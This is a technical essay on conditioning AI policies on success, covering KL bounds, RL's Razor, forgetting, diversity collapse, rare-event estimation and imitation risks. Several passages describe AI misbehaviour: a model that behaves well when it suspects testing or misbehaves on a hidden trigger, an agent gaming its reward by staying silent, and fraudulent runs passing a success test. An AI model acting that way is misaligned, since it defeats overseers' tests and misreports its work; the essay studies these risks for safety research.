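A developer who looks only at successful answers could easily miss it. Although one in ten prompts to the deployed model is hard, easy prompts account for 99.98% of the successes, so a collection of 10,000 successful answers would contain about two answers to hard prompts.

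Limiting the number of attempts per prompt limits the risk of catastrophe. If the model draws at most ten answers and returns a failure when none succeeds, no answer to any prompt becomes more than ten times as likely, so the risk is at most 0.1% whatever the mix of prompts. The model still succeeds on 99.9% of easy prompts, but on only 1% of hard ones, where it can't do much better at this level of risk.

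### Is the shift dangerous?

The coin example directly tests Russo's claim that exact success conditioning can't cause a dangerous distribution shift. The part about performance holds. The agent's success rate rises from 50.05% to 100%, a relative gain of 0.998, which is exactly the figure the identity gives.

The trust region offers much less protection than its name suggests. In bad conditions, the chi-squared divergence of π+ from the base policy is 999. But the constraint weights each state by its visits in successful runs, and only one successful run in 1,001 had bad conditions, so the weighted total is also 0.998. Weighting each state by how often π+ visits it would give a total of 499.5.

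A policy can therefore change completely in half of its runs and still count as only moderately changed by this measure. The limit equals the total action-influence and is not a safety margin that somebody chose. It is largest where the choice of action matters most to success, as in the coin example, where success depends on one rare action.

Russo's claim is right if "dangerous" means likely to reduce success, but wrong for harms that the success test doesn't measure. The warning sign Russo describes doesn't help with those harms, because the agent causes them while changing a great deal and succeeding every time.

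The quantity M in Russo's analysis would give a better warning. It appears in the bound √(M × Δ/2) on how much success an imperfect copy of π+ can lose, where Δ is the copy's excess training loss. The main text defines M as the largest ratio of d+(s) to the average number of visits under π+. The proof requires the largest value of the inverse ratio, and the coin example shows that the printed definition can't be right. A copy that uses the drastic action in only 10% of bad cases loses 45 percentage points of success, but with the printed M, about 2, the bound allows a loss of only 4.8 points. With the ratio inverted, M is about 500 and the bound allows 76 points. Designers could also learn from this value that the agent will meet some states about 500 times as often as the successful runs did. In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, M is 1 under either definition.

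The result of Brandfonbrener and colleagues has the same limitation. Their bound allows any amount of randomness in the starting state, because an agent that sees its starting state can respond to it. Treating the coin as part of the starting state makes everything afterwards deterministic, so ε is zero. Conditioning then yields the policy with the highest success rate, but that policy is catastrophic half the time.

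### The smallest change when luck is fixed

In a random environment, π+ is no longer the policy that reaches a given success rate with the smallest KL change. To find that policy, the agent has to treat the environment's probabilities as fixed.

Ordinary inference is risk-seeking because it is too optimistic about luck. Sergey Levine's tutorial, *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how to correct this by keeping the environment's probabilities at their true values and changing only the policy. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) uses the same correction for agents whose goal is to make some event happen, such as a robot reaching a desired position.

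When a new policy and the base policy face the same environment, the environment's factors cancel in the ratio of their trajectory probabilities, so the chain rule leaves only the divergences between their action choices. To find the least divergence for a success target p, give success a reward of λ, give failure zero, and maximise

λ × (probability of success) − D(P‖P0).

Let W(s) be the best achievable value of this objective from state s onwards, with W = λ after a success and W = 0 after a failure. Working backwards from the end of the run,

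U(s, a) = Σ Pr(s' | s, a) × W(s')
W(s) = log Σ π0(a | s) × exp(U(s, a))
π(a | s) = π0(a | s) × exp(U(s, a) − W(s)).

The last two lines apply the same exponential tilt to one step. The first line makes the correction by taking the plain average of W over the next states. Ordinary inference would use log Σ Pr(s' | s, a) × exp(W(s')), which is optimistic because the luckiest outcomes dominate the sum. With λ = 10, an action that succeeds half the time has U = 5 under the plain average and 9.3 under ordinary inference. An action that always succeeds has U = 10 under both.

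Raising λ raises the success rate continuously, so the designers increase λ until the rate reaches p. Any other policy that succeeds with probability at least p must have at least as large a divergence as the resulting policy, since otherwise it would score higher on the objective. The highest reachable target is the best success rate available from actions the base policy sometimes takes. This may be well below 1, and in Russo's two-arm example it is 0.505.

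The gambling task shows how π+ differs from this solution. If a reward of 1 counts as success, the three actions succeed 0%, 50% and 100% of the time, and π+ succeeds 83.3% of the time with a divergence of 0.462 nats. The corrected policy reaches the same success rate with a divergence of 0.368 nats. It takes the safe action more often, 73% of the time instead of 67%, but still gives a 6% probability to the gamble that never succeeds, because dropping that action entirely would increase the divergence at the same success rate.

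In the coin example, the agent has a real choice only in bad conditions. If it takes the drastic action there with probability x, it succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.5x, so a target success probability of p requires x = 2p − 1. The probability of catastrophe is then 0.5x, or p − 0.5. The table compares this with the whole-run mixture, which the agent could achieve only if it controlled the coin.

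| Success target | Divergence, coin fixed (nats) | Catastrophe, coin fixed | Divergence, coin controlled (nats) | Catastrophe, coin controlled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 1% | 0.0002 | 0.05% |
| 0.75 | 1.38 | 25% | 0.13 | 0.07% |
| 0.9 | 2.51 | 40% | 0.37 | 0.09% |
| 1 | 3.45 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.10% |

Finding the true minimum doesn't make the agent safe. Above a 50% success rate, each additional percentage point of success raises the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point, because only the drastic action can produce further success. This is true however the policy is chosen.

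The choice of target therefore matters much more here than it did for the assistant. Lowering the target from 1 to 0.51 cuts the risk from 50% to 1%, while lowering the assistant's target from 1 to 0.9 cut its risk by only about a tenth. Designers who know how often the task is achievable by ordinary means can set the target near that rate. Those who don't can look for a sharp rise in divergence as they raise the target. In this example, the divergence grows by a factor of nearly 70 between targets of 0.51 and 0.75.

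Designers can also cap the multiplier instead of requiring success. This works however random the environment is, as long as the cap applies to the policy the agent actually follows. A cap of 1/q, about 2, keeps the risk within 0.1%, the limit given by the original bound. The agent then succeeds 50.1% of the time, hardly more than under the base policy.

Kosoy's extension of quantilizers, in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, already treats the environment as fixed, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* searches only among the visit frequencies that some real policy could produce. In the coin example, an agent that takes the drastic action with probability x in bad conditions causes catastrophes 1,000x times as often as the base policy does. Kosoy's penalty is η times the largest visit ratio, so the objective is 0.5 + 0.5x − 1,000ηx for any x of at least 0.001. The agent should therefore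 keep to the base policy if η is above 0.0005 and always take the drastic action in bad conditions if η is below that. Since η stands for the average harm the base policy might be doing, and catastrophes happen in 0.0005 of its runs, one catastrophe could be as bad as one failed run at this threshold. If designers think a catastrophe could be worse than that, the penalty favors keeping the base policy.

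## Whether training reaches the success-conditioned policy

A success-or-failure reward without a KL penalty gives the same score to every policy that always succeeds, so the training algorithm determines which one a model learns. Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning favours the one closest to the base policy, which they call RL's Razor. Their experiments give good evidence that reinforcement learning changes a model less than supervised training on another model's answers does. They also present a theorem that reinforcement learning reaches the smallest possible change, but this is true only in special cases, and in several experiments models end up with a different policy.

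### The theorem and its assumptions

Policy gradient methods adjust a model's parameters in the direction that raises its expected reward fastest. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these methods as alternating between two projections. Let πt be the current policy and Π the set of policies the model can represent.

1. Find the distribution qt that always succeeds and has the smallest D(qt‖πt). This is πt conditioned on success.
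2. Find the policy in Π with the smallest D(qt‖π), and make it the next policy. This is ordinary supervised training on the successful outputs.

By the theorem, repeating these steps leads to the policy with the smallest D(π‖π0) among those in Π that always succeed. The theorem applies when Π is an exponential family, which is a set of distributions produced by tilting one distribution by different weights on some fixed features. Every policy in Π must also give every output nonzero probability, and at least one must always succeed.

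If the model can represent the success-conditioned policy, one exact round of training reaches it and later rounds change nothing. The general statement is wrong. Its assumptions conflict, because a policy that gives every output some probability must sometimes fail. Adding the family's limiting policies to Π removes this conflict, but the conclusion can still be false.

Suppose a policy makes two independent yes-or-no choices, each with probability one half, and fails only if it chooses no and then yes. Such policies form an exponential family. Among the successes, the first choice is yes two thirds of the time and the second is yes one third of the time, so the best-fitting independent policy has those probabilities. Sampling from the new policy and refitting to its successes gives 3/4 and 1/4, and another round gives 4/5 and 1/5. The policy tends towards always choosing yes and then no,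 which has a KL divergence of ln 4, or 1.39 nats, from the starting policy. Always choosing yes first and leaving the second choice at one half would also guarantee success, with a divergence of 0.69 nats.

The theorem also allows inexact supervised steps, as long as their errors have a finite sum, but this doesn't guarantee that training reaches the success-conditioned policy either. Suppose one inexact step makes the assistant's careful and hurried successes equally common. Even exact later steps would preserve these proportions, and the assistant would end up 4.06 nats from the base policy instead of 3.91.

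Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form an exponential family, and they present the theorem as an explanation of a bias seen in practice. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation than as a guarantee.

### REINFORCE as conditioning with fresh data

Russo connects success conditioning to REINFORCE, a classic policy gradient algorithm. Take a policy with parameters θ0 and success rate J, collect its successful runs, and let ℓ be the loss for imitating them, which is minus their average log-probability. At θ0,

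−∇ℓ = ∇J / J.

One imitation step on a policy's own successes is a REINFORCE step with the step size multiplied by 1/J, where J is the policy's success probability. The gradient of J is the average, over all runs, of the reward times the gradient of the run's log-probability. Failures have zero reward and contribute nothing to this average, so averaging over successes alone divides the result by J.

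The two procedures differ after that step. A developer who keeps training on the same successes has a fixed target, the original policy conditioned on success. REINFORCE discards the data and collects new successes from the updated policy, so its target changes with the policy and carries over any change in the proportions among successes. Russo warns that repeated conditioning could stall if it collapses onto a degenerate policy.

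### Likelier successes grow faster

A softmax policy shows how the proportions change. It gives each output y an adjustable number θ(y), called a logit, and a probability π(y) proportional to exp(θ(y)). With a reward R(y) of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the gradient of the success rate J with respect to θ(y) is

π(y) × (R(y) − J).

A successful output's logit therefore rises in proportion to the output's current probability. For the assistant, if each kind of plan is treated as one output, the logit of careful success initially rises about three times as fast as that of hurried success and 300 times as fast as that of success by catastrophic means. The log of the probability ratio between two successful outputs i and j changes at a rate of (π(i) − π(j)) × (1 − J), so the ratio keeps growing in favor of the more likely output.

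Let w(y) = exp(θ(y)) be the weight of output y. With exact gradients and very small steps, 1/w(y) falls at the same rate for every success, which is (1 − J) divided by the sum of all the weights. The most likely success has the smallest 1/w, so its 1/w reaches zero first. Its weight then grows without limit while the weights of the other successes stay finite, and the policy ends up producing that one output every time.

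The table compares the assistant trained this way with the smallest-change mixture, both at a success rate of 90%.

| | Smallest-change mixture | Plain gradient |
|---|---:|---:|
| Careful success | 67.5% | 87.9% |
| Hurried success | 22.3% | 2.1% |
| Success by catastrophic means | 0.225% | 0.015% |
| Failure | 10% | 10% |
| Divergence from base policy (nats) | 3.20 | 3.38 |

The drift makes the assistant safer here only because its most likely way of succeeding happens to be careful. The gradient acts on individual outputs, not kinds of output. Suppose careful and hurried success each consisted of 1,000 equally likely plans, while only one plan succeeded by catastrophic means. The catastrophic plan's base probability would be 0.00005, compared with 0.000015 for each careful plan. Training would eventually make the assistant choose the catastrophic plan every time, multiplying its probability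 by 20,000, whereas conditioning on success would multiply it by 50.

A natural gradient avoids the drift. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, rather than its logits. For a softmax policy, it adds R(y) − J to each logit, so every success gets the same increase and the ratios between their probabilities stay fixed. At each success rate it passes through, the policy is the mixture with the smallest KL change from the base policy, and it approaches the success-conditioned policy.

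A small simulation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* shows the same drift under GRPO. The policy had three correct outputs, and the log-ratio between the likelier and rarer ones grew until the output that was most likely at the start had nearly all the probability. In a large model, outputs share parameters, so their probabilities can't move as independently as they do in a softmax table. The calculation shows that rewarding success doesn't by itself preserve the base policy's proportions, but it can't be used to predict how far a particular language model will drift.

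### Evidence from forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues reached this question while studying catastrophic forgetting, in which training on a new task damages a model's existing abilities. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA 7B, a robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. Their reinforcement learning rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. For comparison, they also used supervised training on correct demonstrations from other models. They trained dozens of models with different settings for each method.

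At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning had hardly changed the models' scores on unrelated tests, while supervised training had lowered them, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

To find the cause, the team compared four training objectives on the chemistry questions.

| Objective | Source of answers | Learns from wrong answers? |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Current model | Yes |
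| 1–0 Reinforce | Current model | No |
| Supervised training | Fixed data | No |
| SimPO | Fixed data | Yes |

The two methods that used the current model's answers caused less forgetting and less divergence from the base model at the same accuracy. Learning from wrong answers made little difference. These results support the idea that sampling from the current model keeps training near the model's existing behaviour.

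The team then tested how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. In a toy task, a small network received an image of a handwritten digit and had to output any digit of the same parity (even or odd), so each image had five correct answers. The team measured forgetting by how much worse the network became at classifying pictures of clothing. A curve based on KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), while changes in the network's weights or internal activations explained no more than 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

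The best predictor of forgetting was D(π0‖π), the opposite direction from the D(π‖π0) in the theorem. The theorem's direction did almost as well in the toy task, with an R² of 0.93. At any success target below 1, the same mixture minimises both, but the two increase by different amounts as reliability rises. Moving the assistant's mixture from 90% to 99% success raises D(π‖π0) from 3.20 to 3.82 nats but roughly doubles D(π0‖π), from 2.16 to 4.42. A law that predicts forgetting from D(π0‖π) is therefore weaker support for minimising D(π‖π0) than one might assume from both being called KL.

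In the same toy task, training on labels from the "oracle", the always-correct distribution closest to the base policy, caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This is good evidence for aiming at the smallest change, and suggests that reinforcement learning had not reached it.

The toy task probably makes reinforcement learning look too good compared with ordinary supervised training. The network first learned labels chosen at random from the five correct digits, so the correct answers started out roughly equally likely, and a policy gradient had little difference between them to amplify. One of the supervised runs then trained the network to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. That target has a KL divergence of ln 5, or 1.61 nats, from the base policy even if the network was perfectly pretrained, although a target with almost no divergence was available.

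### When a model's own successes are not enough

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found severe forgetting when they trained models on the base model's own correct answers. Those answers are samples from the success-conditioned distribution, so training on them should cause little forgetting if the smallest change prevents it. They trained Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic puzzles, then measured the average drop in accuracy on other tasks. The table gives their results for the smallest Llama model.

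| Trained on | Source of training answers | D(π0‖π) | Drop on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Instructions | Base model's successes | 52.4 | 6.9 |
| | Larger model's successes | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| | Current model (GRPO) | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Knowledge | Base model's successes | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| | Larger model's successes | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| | Current model (GRPO) | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| Arithmetic | Base model's successes | 796.7 | 25.3 |
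| | Larger model's successes | 1,254.7 | 24.2 |
| | Current model (GRPO) | 70.6 | −0.6 |

The divergences show that training on the base model's successes did not produce the success-conditioned policy, or anything near it. For a mixture with success rate p, D(π0‖π) is at most ln(1/(1 − p)), so a mixture that failed once in a million runs would be at most 13.8 nats from the base model. If the table's figures are averages per response, the models trained on their own successes moved several times further than that on every task, and so did the GRPO model on arithmetic, although it showed no forgetting.

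The most likely reason is that a small sample doesn't fully represent the distribution it came from. Chen and colleagues drew five answers per prompt, kept the correct ones and trained on them twice. A network can learn the details of those few answers instead of the distribution they were drawn from. Shenfeld and colleagues' oracle didn't have this problem, because there were only ten possible labels and the team knew the exact probability of each.

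The two studies also describe different experiments in similar terms. Shenfeld and colleagues describe 1–0 Reinforce as supervised training on a model's correct answers, but it draws new answers from the current model at every step. They trained their supervised language models on outputs from DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, so they never tested training on a fixed set of the base model's own answers. The learning rate may also matter. Chen and colleagues used a rate of 0.0001 for their smallest models, slightly above the highest rate Shenfeld and colleagues tried. A rate ten times lower reduced forgetting, but the models failed to reach the same accuracy on the new task, even with more training.

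When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each pass through the prompts, supervised training caused little or no forgetting and matched or exceeded the accuracy of the other supervised runs. The KL penalty wasn't responsible for GRPO's advantage, since removing it made little difference except for Llama models trained on instructions. These results support Shenfeld and colleagues on the value of current data, but they also mean a developer can't get a minimal change just by filtering one batch of the base model's outputs and training on what is left.

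Chen and colleagues also found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting, with a correlation of 0.52 across all their models, methods and tasks. The link is weaker partly because the correlation pools tasks whose divergences differ by a factor of 20 or more, so it isn't directly comparable with an R² of 0.71. But within the knowledge task, training on the base model's successes produced a smaller divergence than training on the larger model's successes and still caused more forgetting, so divergence on the new task doesn't determine forgetting.

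Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, study a simplified model with one old behaviour and one new one. Let b be the probability the model gives the old behaviour. If the behaviours never overlap, supervised training on new data alone has a loss of ln(1/(1 − b)) plus a term that doesn't depend on b. The loss is lowest at b = 0, so training removes the old behaviour even if the model already performs it perfectly. They prove that reinforcement learning keeps the old behaviour when it minimises D(π‖target) and the target includes that behaviour.

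The contrast comes more from the targets than from the direction of the divergence. If the target contained only the new behaviour, D(π‖target) would be infinite for any b above zero, so reinforcement learning would also have to drop the old behaviour. In the other direction, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan show that supervised training keeps the old behaviour at a rate of λ if a fraction λ of its data comes from that behaviour. The result explains why a model needs some signal about what to preserve, but it doesn't show that a reward for success provides that signal.

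### Self-distillation

Training on the current model's outputs isn't enough to reach the success-conditioned policy either. Wang and colleagues call the smallest-change mixture the "Razor policy", and their theorem on excess divergence shows that self-distillation doesn't reach it whenever the model's better-informed copy has different preferences.

In the experiments, the self-distilled model learned quickly but forgot a lot. After training on mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56% on a competition test, compared with 45% under GRPO and 33% before training. The models then trained on science, tool use and coding in turn. Afterwards, the self-distilled model's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and it scored 10% on tool use, compared with 49% for the original model. A version whose teaching copy changed more quickly collapsed almost completely. The GRPO model finished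 above the original in every category.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because self-distillation used a learning rate ten times as high as GRPO's and four times as many questions per batch. The theorem covers only self-distillation, so it doesn't show that GRPO reaches the Razor policy. Most of the drift that Wang and colleagues report is in the model's weights and in numerical representations of its answers, not in the excess divergence that the theorem describes.

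### Loss of diversity

A model trained on a new task can keep its other abilities and still lose most of its ways of succeeding at that task. For example, a model rewarded for mentioning Paris can get the maximum reward by writing only "Paris". Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, note that language models trained on such rewards often degenerated, producing incoherent text that raised their scores.

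Measuring diversity gives a direct test of whether training has reached the success-conditioned policy, because conditioning leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built a set of problems with many correct solutions and programs that identify which solution an answer uses. Their measure is the probability that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

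1 − Σ (share of correct answers that use each solution)².

For the assistant's three kinds of success, this quantity is 0.38 under both the base policy and the success-conditioned policy. It is 0.05 for the assistant trained with the plain gradient to a 90% success rate.

d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three reinforcement learning methods on five kinds of problem, and diversity fell in 14 of the 15 combinations. On Python problems, the original model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After one of the methods, that number was as low as 22. The measure covers only problems with enough correct answers, so training may have changed which problems count as well as how the model solves them. That could account for some of the fall, but probably not for one so consistent.

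The strongest commercial models also repeat themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was right every time, but two answers to the same problem were identical 95% of the time. Without the corresponding base model, nobody can tell how much of this repetition came from reinforcement learning.

Lost diversity can also make a model worse at hard problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) examines why reinforcement learning often raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds but lowers the chance that at least one of several hundred does. Exact conditioning could never do this, since every attempt would succeed on any problem the base model sometimes solves. According to the paper, once a model can solve a problem occasionally, further training on it barely raises the chance of at least one success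 in many attempts, but still concentrates probability on answers that were already likely. Updating only on problems where no sampled answer had succeeded raised the chance of at least one success in 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult tests.

Researchers disagree about the cause of the collapse. Kruszewski and colleagues and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attribute it to the direction of the KL divergence, because minimising D(π‖target) lets a policy ignore parts of the target. d'Aliberti and colleagues attribute it to the training process, which reinforces common solutions more because they are sampled more often. The softmax calculation supports d'Aliberti and colleagues' explanation, since the softmax policy collapses even though it can represent the success-conditioned distribution exactly.

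The direction of the KL divergence matters when the model can't represent the target. In the example with two independent choices, the success-conditioned distribution gives each of the three successful pairs a probability of one third. The representable policies closest to it by D(π‖target) always succeed but drop one of the three pairs. The one closest by D(target‖π) keeps all three but fails one time in nine. Developers with a limited model therefore have to choose between reliability and variety. By the identity behind the main theorem, the policies that drop a pair also have the smallest KL change from the base policy among representable policies that always succeed.

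### Aiming at the filtered base policy

Some remedies for collapse move the model away from the base policy's proportions in the opposite direction. d'Aliberti and colleagues stored one example of each solution a model found and kept training on all of them equally, which raised both accuracy and diversity. But training on them equally also makes rare solutions closer in frequency to common ones, and some may be rare because people avoid them. If the assistant's three kinds of success became equally common, a third of its runs would succeed by catastrophic means, compared with 0.25% under the success-conditioned policy.

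Khalifa and colleagues instead train a model to match the success-conditioned distribution itself. The training texts come from a sampling model that improves over time, so each successful text x gets a weight of

P0(x) / (probability of x under the sampling model).

If the sampling model produces a text twice as often as the original did, that text counts half as much. REINFORCE has no such correction, so its drift accumulates. The method replaces the sampling model only when the newly trained model is closer to the target.

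Kruszewski and colleagues apply the same target to reasoning, using a family of divergences that lets developers trade reliability against variety. On theorem proving in the Lean language, their method solved a wider range of problems than any earlier method they compared it with. It also gave the best available trade-off between that range and the success rate of a single attempt.

Neither a close fit to this target nor a KL limit guarantees the bound on catastrophe. With a D(target‖π) of 0.05 nats, the assistant's risk of catastrophe could still be about 5%. Developers who need the bound have to sample from the frozen base model or cap the multiplier.

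## What the guarantee assumes about the base policy and the success test

A developer who draws from a frozen base model until a run succeeds gets the success-conditioned policy, whose risk of catastrophe is at most c/q. Whether that risk is low depends on how often the base model itself causes catastrophes, which the bound takes as given. The guarantee is also worth less if the success test accepts runs that only look successful, because conditioning makes those runs more common too.

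### How rare is catastrophe under the base policy?

Suppose the assistant's designers want the conditioned risk to be at most one in 10,000. With q = 0.02, the base catastrophe rate must be at most two in a million. They need about 1.5 million runs of the base policy without a catastrophe to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. They only have to inspect the successful runs, about 30,000, because conditioning removes catastrophes that fail the success test. But if the inspectors recognise only one catastrophe in ten, the same confidence takes 15 million runs.

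Designers who can easily recognise a catastrophe would do better to reject it immediately. Estimating c is useful when recognition is slow or difficult, for instance when the harm appears months later. If nobody would recognise the catastrophe even afterwards, the designers cannot estimate c from any number of runs and can rely only on their general trust in the base policy.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, wants to estimate such probabilities without waiting for a catastrophe. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineering assistant and a catastrophe detector, a program that flags suggestions likely to cause large-scale harm. Running the detector on every suggestion would take too much computation. Testers usually search for inputs that set off such a detector, but they can miss rare ones, and a system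 that intends harm may behave well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the probability of a rare event from the network's structure instead of by direct sampling. In an example from ARC's *Competing with sampling*, a detector fires only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds one time in a million. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities and multiply them, giving 10^(−18). Measuring the combined probability directly would take about 10^18 samples.

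It is hard to tell which quantities are independent. ARC describes a network whose first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The second layer recomputes the function and checks that the two answers agree. They always do, but an estimator that models one layer at a time treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several estimators of how often a language model would choose a particular token after random text of a given kind. They used models with one, two and four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimator could use only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

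The best estimators used importance sampling, which draws inputs that make the rare token more likely and then reweights them to correct for the bias. A method closer to ARC's approach split the network's final activations into two parts and treated them as independent, so 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion combinations. It beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. ARC still prefers this kind of method because importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the event.

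Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimate the probability of a rare token in stages. They keep the internal states that come closest to producing the token, generate new states near them, repeat, and multiply the fractions that survive each stage. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, this method matched or beat the independence method. When they penalised underestimates much more, the independence method could do better because it tends to guess too high. For designers who rely on c/q, overestimating c is safer, since an underestimate may make the bound false.

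Importance sampling also works on whole answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 importance samples gave about the same estimate of a model's rate of harmful answers as 10,000 ordinary samples, for most of the requests in one safety benchmark. A similar reduction would bring the assistant's 1.5 million runs down to 150,000. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from small tests to the scale of deployment, which works only if the test queries resemble those users will send.

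The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since beaten sampling in one setting. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple random-weight networks without running them. With the compute needed for N samples, it sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. The method doesn't yet work for trained networks. AIcrowd, which is running a contest with ARC to improve such methods, says they break down as networks get deeper.

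David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, doubts that the approach will produce usable estimates. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi imagines a model that behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind at once, and a sample of 10,000 prompts in which each property appears twice. The chance of all three is about eight in a trillion if the properties are independent, but two in 10,000, or 25 million times as high, if they always occur together. The true chance depends on what people write, so it can't be found by analyzing the model. A deceptive model could also misbehave only after seeing a signal that testers can't produce, such as the prime factors of a very large number.

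ARC replies that its estimates need only be as good as the model's own knowledge of when it will misbehave. That could be enough to catch a model that plans a catastrophe, but the c/q bound requires an actual number, which must cover accidents as well as planned catastrophes. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, ARC's executive director, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. For now, designers who want a small c need a very large number of runs.

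### When the base policy is an imitation

The base policy is usually a model trained to imitate the trusted people, so the c in the bound is the model's catastrophe rate, not theirs. Training reduces KL(people ‖ model), which is barely increased by behaviour that only the model shows. If the model does something in 0.1% of runs that people never do, this adds only 0.001 nats to that divergence, even though KL(model ‖ people) is infinite. If that behaviour is catastrophic and always passes the test, conditioning at q = 0.02 raises it to 5% of runs.

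Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem remains even for an ideal imitator with a lot of data. Their imitator is Bayesian. It assigns weight to every computable hypothesis about how people act, and each extra bit in a hypothesis's program halves that weight.

Any hypothesis that fits the data can be altered so that it stops acting like a person and maximises reward once a simple event occurs that has never happened before. Because the event hasn't happened yet, the altered hypothesis fits the data just as well. If the extra code takes Δ bits, the altered hypothesis keeps at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. An agent that makes this switch therefore diverges from the imitator by at most about Δ bits in total, however long it maximises reward.

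More data closes the loophole very slowly. As simple events occur, the simplest event that hasn't yet happened takes more code to describe. But Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

This argument is much stronger against a limit on KL divergence than against conditioning on success. Suppose the extra code takes 100 bits, or 69 nats. An agent that may diverge by 0.1 nats per token can make the switch after about 700 tokens. Conditioning at q = 0.02 makes the switch at most 50 times as likely, and 50 times 2^(−100) is still negligible. But within an unfamiliar situation where ordinary behaviour almost never succeeds, the multiplier can be far above 50. Real models also make errors that are much more likely than this switch, and those errors can matter even at a multiplier of 50.

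Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model, which served as the base policy and also played a student. The agent played a teacher, and its reward depended on how positive the student's replies were. It could diverge from the base policy by at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

When allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the scoring program counted each empty reply as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. Much of the agent's divergence came from the first few silent turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing added very little divergence. With 10 nats, the agent did this less reliably. A second language model compared transcripts and preferred the base model's teaching to the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent's 89% of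 the time.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the base model shows it once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are repeatedly silent even that often, and infer that the agent's behaviour diverged more from people's than from Mixtral's, which is plausible but which they didn't measure. The experiment gives good evidence that an agent can push a language model into a simple habit with only a small KL divergence. As they acknowledge, it doesn't test whether maximising reward is simple enough to be such a habit.

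Their proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps all the hypotheses that remain plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. As long as the true description of the trusted people is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never gives an action more probability than those people would.

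This repair also works for the bound on catastrophe. If designers condition the pessimistic imitator on succeeding without help, the risk of catastrophe is at most c/q, where c is the people's own catastrophe rate and q is the imitator's chance of succeeding unaided. If requests for help cut the imitator's success rate from 0.02 to 0.01, the largest possible multiplier on c doubles from 50 to 100, but the bound now rules out catastrophes that people would never cause.

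The main obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with several separately trained models. They hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the models might all miss the same hypothesis. People must also be available to help, although the theory implies that requests for help become rare over time.

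### When the test accepts false successes

Suppose that 2% of the base policy's runs truly succeed, and another 0.5% are fraudulent runs that the test also accepts. The test then accepts 2.5% of runs, and conditioning on acceptance makes each of them 40 times as likely. Fraud rises from 0.5% of runs to 20%.

Conditioning keeps the base policy's ratio of four true successes to one fraud, so on harder tasks, where true success is rarer, a larger share of accepted runs is fraudulent. If true success had a base probability of 0.0002 and fraud stayed at 0.005, 96% of accepted runs would be fraudulent. An agent that seems equally reliable on both tasks may be doing almost no honest work on the harder one.

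A second check that catches 90% of the frauds that pass the first, and wrongly rejects 1% of the true successes, would cut fraud from 20% to 2.5% and add 0.21 nats to the divergence. It would help much less if frauds that pass the first check also tend to pass the second.

Designers can also make honest success easier. In one proposal for AI systems with little impact on the world, the designers ask for a single paperclip, give no credit for more, and leave steel and simple machinery within reach. In the example above, raising the base probability of true success to 0.2 would reduce fraud to 2.4% of accepted runs without changing the test. But this approach works only for tasks that people already know roughly how to do safely.

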